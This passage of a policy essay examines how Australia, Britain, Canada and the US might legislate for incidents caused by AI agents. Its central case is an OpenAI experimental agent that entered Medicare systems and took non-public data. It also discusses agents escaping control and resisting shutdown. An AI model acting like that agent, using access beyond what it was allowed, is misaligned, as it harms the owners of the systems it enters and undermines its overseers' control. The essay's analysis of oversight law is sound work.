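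Going to OpenAI made sense because it had the logs, controlled the agent, and could change how it ran its tests. A complaint to the American government might have produced only a statement that the matter was private. In the article for the Lowy Institute, Alpert adds that Washington has been promoting American AI to its allies as "trusted technology", and argues that an alliance is information about the people behind a system and not about what the system will do. A private apology has limits, though, because OpenAI's promises do not bind other laboratories or create any obligation between the two governments.

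Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reports that Albanese also used the incident to argue for global safeguards. The UN Security Council discussed AI and international security on 23 September. White reports that Altman told the council each government should decide how to put standards into its own law, with international agreement on what good evidence, safeguards and oversight look like. France asked for independent evaluations of models and clear liability for AI-related cyber incidents. These proposals concern future obligations, and none gave Australia a claim over what had happened in June.

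More practically, PM&C's review advised the government to keep encouraging AI developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. A laboratory with staff and computers in Sydney is subject to Australian courts and warrants. If its agent started causing harm, officials could order the company to stop it without first asking whether international law allowed them to act in another country.

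## Drafting an amendment: proposals and objections

If no existing law fits an incident, officials can ask the legislature to change one. The legislature could add autonomous systems to a security agency's threat definition, create an event-based power to stop a dangerous system, put duties and penalties on developers, or require developers to report incidents, and each change would close a different gap.

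| Change | Gap it would close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Wider threat definition | ASIO and CSIS probably have no mandate over harm that nobody intended | The agency might not hear of an incident any sooner, and would still need a power to stop the agent |
| Power to stop a system | Most emergency powers apply to the damaged network and not to the computers running the agent | Officials must know where the agent is, and it must be running where their orders have force |
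| Duties and penalties | Hacking offences require intent or knowledge, which a careless developer may lack | There is nobody to punish if nobody runs the agent |
| Incident reports | Governments rely on developers to come forward | A report does not stop anything, and an agent that nobody runs has nobody to report it |

In the Medicare case, the most obvious failure was that OpenAI told Australia so late. Only a reporting duty deals with that directly, and it is also the change governments are closest to making.

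### Making developers report

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of PM&C's Medicare review on 10 November 2026. Under Recommendation 3, it would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. Accepting this does not oblige anyone to report anything, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation sets no start date. The government's own plans go further, and Information Age reports that a new AI safety regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber security incidents. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in Parliament in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

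Parliament will have to decide what "rapidly" means and when the reporting period begins. If developers had 72 hours to report an intrusion after becoming aware of it, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by 15 August at the latest, because its security team had documented it by 12 August. Australia would have learned of the break-in 26 days earlier than it did, but still more than eight weeks after it happened. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had found the intrusion in its records, so the law should also require developers to check their agents' logs within a fixed time. Otherwise a company could reduce its reporting duties by checking them less often.

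The phrase "misaligned behaviour" is too broad to be the only trigger. An agent that edits the wrong file inside a closed test has misbehaved, but a regulator sent reports of every such error would soon stop reading them. A better trigger would be an agent entering, or trying to enter, a system that the agent's operator has no permission to use. A developer could apply this trigger without first deciding whether anyone intended the intrusion. The law should also name one office to receive the reports, since OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips.

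Recommendation 4 would protect developers who disclose near misses, in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Those protections restrict what Australian agencies can do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident, so that companies are less afraid to ask for help. They make good sense for a victim, but it would be odd if a developer whose agent broke into someone else's system could limit the penalty by confessing early. Parliament could protect reports of near misses but not reports of actual intrusions.

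Britain is at an earlier stage. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". Options include identifying and reporting near misses and learning from AI incidents. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report a significant incident within 24 hours and give a fuller report within 72. But these services are the likely victims. A hospital can report that something got into its network, but perhaps only the developer knows what it was and what task it had. If ministers add loss of control to the Bill without adding developers, they will repeat the weakness of Australia's infrastructure law, which would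 have placed the duty to report the Medicare intrusion on Services Australia.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety. The sixth is the absence of mandatory incident reporting. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. It also notes that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain would therefore have to make reporting a condition of doing business in the country, and even then a foreign laboratory that sold nothing there could ignore the duty.

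Canada's Bill C-8, introduced in June 2025, follows the same pattern as the British Bill. It would require operators of vital systems, such as banks and pipelines, to report cyber security incidents to the Communications Security Establishment, but it would not require a report from a company whose AI agent caused an incident.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega proposes a regime for AI developers that draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Before deploying a powerful system, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the system was safe enough. It would later have to notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help revise the developer's safety and security procedures. Ortega names loss of control among the threats, and the regime would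 apply whether or not a spy or saboteur was found. However, it covers systems only after deployment, so it would have to start earlier to catch incidents during internal work, like those of 2026.

### Punishing a failure to prevent harm

Recommendation 8 of the Australian review asks the Attorney-General's Department to work with the federal police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies to explore changes to the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of AI regulation. Another is a separate offence for a company responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The department could recommend either or both.

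The second option resembles Britain's Bribery Act 2010. Under it, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors must show that a person committed bribery, but not that a director knew about it. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*, explains that the Australian proposal drops the requirement of an underlying crime. It has to, because an AI agent cannot commit a crime.

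Dropping the requirement for an underlying crime would remove the main obstacle to charging OpenAI, but Parliament would still have to define "harmful conduct". Paul Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" could provide a definition. Conduct would be harmful if it would be a crime for an employee to do the same thing deliberately. That test would exclude a chatbot's bad restaurant recommendation but cover the Medicare intrusion, since an employee who deliberately took the same non-public data would probably have committed an access offence.

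A trial would then be about whether the company took reasonable steps. In the Medicare case, a prosecutor could say that OpenAI gave an experimental agent internet access without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI could answer that the task looked harmless. EconoTimes reports that the agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI could add that no comparable break-in was publicly known in June. Bot Mutiny reports that Prime Minister Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the intrusion would have breached the planned laws.

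It also matters who bears the burden of proof. 葉 describes a company as liable unless it can show that it had adequate safeguards, as under the Bribery Act. But the wording of the recommendation makes failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, which prosecutors would normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Because the developer holds the logs and test reports, the burden of proof could decide many cases.

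Michael Duffy, a law academic at Monash University, welcomed the government's interest but expected it would be hard to prove fault and to work out which harms a company could have foreseen. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thought a civil penalty regime would be "much more useful", according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. He compared it to workplace safety law, under which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. That would suit the known incidents well, because a first escape would normally be a civil matter and a company that carried on after several could face prosecution.

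Toby Walsh, who wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI, objects that AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". But a criminal conviction would usually end in a fine too, because a court cannot imprison a company. Walsh's argument better supports making executives personally liable, which Walsh also favours. The "failure to prevent" offence, as worded, does not make them liable.

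The proposed offence would also leave out some of the people and bodies who can cause harm with an agent. AISI, for example, runs risky tests but is part of a government, not a company. A business might also run another developer's open model without safeguards. The developer could hardly monitor every copy, and an offence limited to developers would not cover the business, which could monitor its own. The planned civil duties are broader in one respect, because they would require security controls during both development and deployment.

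British parliamentarians are considering similar ideas. *Guardrails for growth* suggests that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary alongside targeted regulation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists uncertain liability and the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with existing protections. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026), the committee's 20 recommendations would put due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

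Some years earlier, Canada came close to creating a criminal offence through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025. The Act would have punished anyone who made an AI system available knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or reckless as to whether it was, if the harm then happened. It would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because the intrusion did no serious harm to a person or to property and came from an agent that OpenAI had kept for internal use.

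### A power to stop the system

Guardrails for growth also identifies a lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI system. If ministers draft such a power around the word "deployment", it may not cover a laboratory's own tests. The committee treats weak controls on internal use, training and containment as a separate gap, and the events of 2026 suggest that gap is at least as urgent.

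Canada's lapsed bill was better worded. It would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact system" to stop using it or making it available, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. "Using" would cover an internal test, and the minister would not have needed proof that anyone was at fault. But the power depended on regulations to define which systems were high-impact, and on somebody being responsible for the system.

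US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid developers to deploy the most powerful AI systems unless they took part in a government testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or subverts attempts to shut it down. This definition fits undirected agents far better than the foreign power conditions in American intelligence law do. But the ban applies before deployment, so it is more useful for keeping a dangerous model off the market than for stopping an agent that has already escaped.

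Narayan's statement promised a "specialist capability" for responding to major incidents involving AI agents. The government is planning it with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital policy. Narayan mentioned no new legal power for this team, so it would presumably rely on persuasion and existing warrants and notices. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would bring large data centres under regulation and let ministers direct regulated organisations to take specific steps where national security was at risk. A minister might use that power to make a data centre disconnect an agent.

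*Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a set of recommendations written before Australia had an AI Safety Institute, proposes expanding the definition of a critical data storage or processing asset in the country's infrastructure law to include AI systems, models and related infrastructure. The government could then direct an AI laboratory in Sydney much as it can direct a power company. This would close part of the gap between powers over the damaged system and powers over the computers running the agent. The recommendations also include mentioning "AI crises" in the explanatory memorandum, alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. This proposal is weaker because a memorandum can help a court interpret a statute but cannot add a power to it.

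The most useful order for an official during a blackout would require whoever controls the computer running the agent, whether a developer, a customer or a hosting company, to suspend the agent and preserve its records. None of the proposals above quite provides this. The order would apply if the agent was causing serious disruption or was likely to, and it would lapse after a few days unless a judge renewed it. A host that had done nothing wrong should receive compensation. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The order would give that principle some practical effect within one country, but it would be useless against a server abroad.

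### An illustrative clause

None of these official proposals would amend an intelligence agency's threat definition. Australia plans to impose duties on companies, and its review assigns criminal law reform to the Attorney-General's Department. The British statement involves an intelligence agency, since the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, but it proposes no change to the functions of GCHQ or MI5.

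ASIO's Act is a good place to try out such an amendment. Its list of threats is closed, and Parliament has already added one item, border integrity, that does not depend on a hostile actor. The clause below is the author's own illustration, and no government has proposed it:

> "Security" includes protecting Australia and its people from serious harm that an autonomous system causes while outside human control. An autonomous system is an AI system that operates with a level of autonomy.

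The last words come from a description of agentic AI in GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

The clause would not apply to the Medicare incident, because the intrusion did no serious harm. That is sensible, since a regulator could deal with the intrusion and ASIO would have had little to add once OpenAI had explained it.

Suppose a company's research agent blacks out two Australian states. The company could have switched the agent off if anyone had been watching, so a lawyer could argue that the agent was never "outside human control". If that argument succeeded, ASIO would lose its mandate in the kind of case Parliament passed the clause to cover. If the source were unknown, ASIO could not show whether anyone controlled the agent. The clause also applies only once the agent "causes" harm, which is too late for an agency that is supposed to give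 warning.

A local library's faulty bot might send a government website the same request every few seconds without disrupting it. The bot has "a level of autonomy", like much ordinary software, so only the word "serious" excludes it from the proposed amendment. An officer who wanted to open a file could still argue that the next faulty bot might disrupt a hospital.

**A protest group's automated campaign.** Opponents of a new mine use AI agents to send thousands of individual objections to a planning office. The group tells the agents to stop, but a fault keeps them running, and the office's computers go down for two days. The agents are now arguably outside human control, and planning decisions across the state are late. ASIO could treat that as serious harm and investigate the group. This is the worst of the four results, because the only unusual thing the group did was automate its objections.

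A revised version fixes most of these problems:

> (1) "Security" includes protecting essential services from serious disruption that an autonomous system is causing, or is likely to cause, by entering or interfering with a computer without the permission of whoever is responsible for it. (2) Essential services are energy, water, health care, communications, payments and defence. (3) An autonomous system is software that chooses and carries out steps towards a task without a person approving each step. (4) This clause applies whether or not anyone intended or directed the disruption. (5) Lawful advocacy, protest or dissent is not a threat under this clause, even if people use software for it. (6) A warrant that relies on this clause alone may target only a computer on which the system is running. (7) This clause does not reduce anyone's liability, and it expires after five years.

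The grid failure now falls within the clause even if the company could have switched the agent off, and ASIO could act on good evidence that a blackout was coming. The Medicare intrusion stays outside the clause unless there is evidence that the same agent was likely to disrupt an essential service. The library's bot and the campaign also fall outside it, because they used public websites in the ordinary way and did not disrupt an essential service. Paragraph 1 also avoids the problem with Australia's infrastructure law, under which access is unauthorised only if a "person" had no right to cause it.

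The protest case remains difficult if the group's agent breaks into a power company's computers to look for documents about the mine. The break-in would not be lawful protest, so ASIO could get a warrant for the machine running the agent, which might be an organiser's laptop, if a serious disruption was likely.

The clause would need changes in other countries. Canada's Parliament could add a similar paragraph to the CSIS statute's definition of security threats, but limit it to the collection of information under section 12. Otherwise, the paragraph would also widen CSIS's power to disrupt threats, the grounds for declaring a public order emergency, and the scope of other federal laws that use the definition. Britain does not need the clause because MI5's list of threats is not exhaustive. In the United States, one new clause would achieve little because Congress would have to deal separately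 with the foreign element in the counterintelligence definition, FISA and IEEPA.

### Objections to using security law

Civil liberties groups would have good reason to worry about wider surveillance. Once an AI agent counts as a threat, an agency can say that it needs to understand the engineers who built it, their employer and the researchers who warned about the flaw. It could then collect information about these people's friends and political opinions. Canada's police security service showed in the 1970s how far such reasoning can go. Paragraph 6 gives real protection by limiting warrants to the machine, but ASIO could still collect information about people by less intrusive means. To address this objection, a legislature could also require ASIO to delete what it held on anyone who turned out not to have directed the agent.

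Secrecy would itself cause harm. After an agent escapes, other laboratories need to know how it got out, and other victims need to check their systems. A regulator can publish its findings, but a security service cannot easily share what it knows. Information Age reported on 11 November that the government had not yet released the full Medicare review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. PM&C's report has since become public, but the delay shows how readily a government may treat even a minor incident as sensitive. Secrecy would also make compensation harder to get, because people would have to prove what caused their loss without seeing the evidence.

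The usual reply is that a security service and a regulator can both work on the same incident, which is true if the law says which of them keeps the main file. If the developer reports to the regulator first, and the regulator passes the case to ASIO only when there is a sign of foreign state involvement or a danger to essential services, most of the evidence stays outside the security service.

A threat definition that names AI systems could also help companies escape blame. Bot Mutiny quotes an Australian government media release saying that "a rogue AI agent" had infiltrated the government's websites. This description makes the agent sound like the culprit and OpenAI like a bystander. If a statute listed autonomous systems beside spies and terrorists, a company might present itself as another victim of its own software. That would be a poor legal argument, because a threat definition does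 not decide who is liable, as paragraph 7 expressly states. The political risk is more serious, because a government that has sent in its security service may feel less need to set up a regulator. It would therefore be unwise to pass the clause before the duties on developers.

Another objection is that any definition of an autonomous system will soon be out of date. GAO's phrase "a level of autonomy" could describe almost any software within a few years. A numerical definition can instead become too narrow. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but a smaller model could be equally capable and stay under that limit. Britain's Parliament avoided the problem in 1990 by leaving "computer" undefined in the Computer Misuse Act, so courts can apply the Act to a smartphone. The revised clause relies more on the harm than on the technology,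 so it would lose little if the definition in paragraph 3 became too wide. Australia's Parliament could even delete the reference to autonomous systems, but ASIO's remit would then also cover careless software updates. A five-year expiry date is clumsy, but it would force Parliament to review the wording.

### The case for leaving security law alone

Some lawyers would accept all of these safeguards and still call the clause unnecessary. In every 2026 incident with a known source, the operator could switch the agent off and held its records, so a reporting duty would get the facts to the government faster than surveillance of the company. ASIO's usual methods would add little, because nobody had planned these intrusions. If the source is unknown, ASIO and CSIS can already investigate when they have enough reason to suspect a foreign state. The other three changes would deal with most of what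 remains.

Better defences would also reduce the need for new powers. Narayan reported that two British pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 government departments. Australia's review recommended exposing fewer government systems to the internet, and it asked agencies responsible for national crisis plans to report by the end of 2026 on how AI affects the hazards they cover. These measures work against any intruder and do not require anyone to investigate an engineer.

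The argument is weakest for an agent that has no operator. A reporting duty and a "failure to prevent" offence both assume a company operates the agent, and a power to stop the system assumes officials can find the computer it runs on. Finding it might take months of intelligence work, some of it secret, after the evidence has ruled out a foreign state. The police could do some of this work, but only while they had reason to suspect a crime.

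No such agent is known to exist, but the prospect may be getting closer. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs on 30 November, AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (exchange reproduced in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI also said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare a law, but a poor one for giving a security service new powers immediately.

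Australia and Canada should first legislate for incident reports, duties on developers and a power to stop an AI system, leaving their threat definitions unchanged for now. They could still publish a draft clause for civil liberties groups and AI developers to criticise. If an operator then reported that it had lost control of an AI agent and could not regain it, the country's parliament would already have a debated text and would not have to write one during an emergency such as a blackout.
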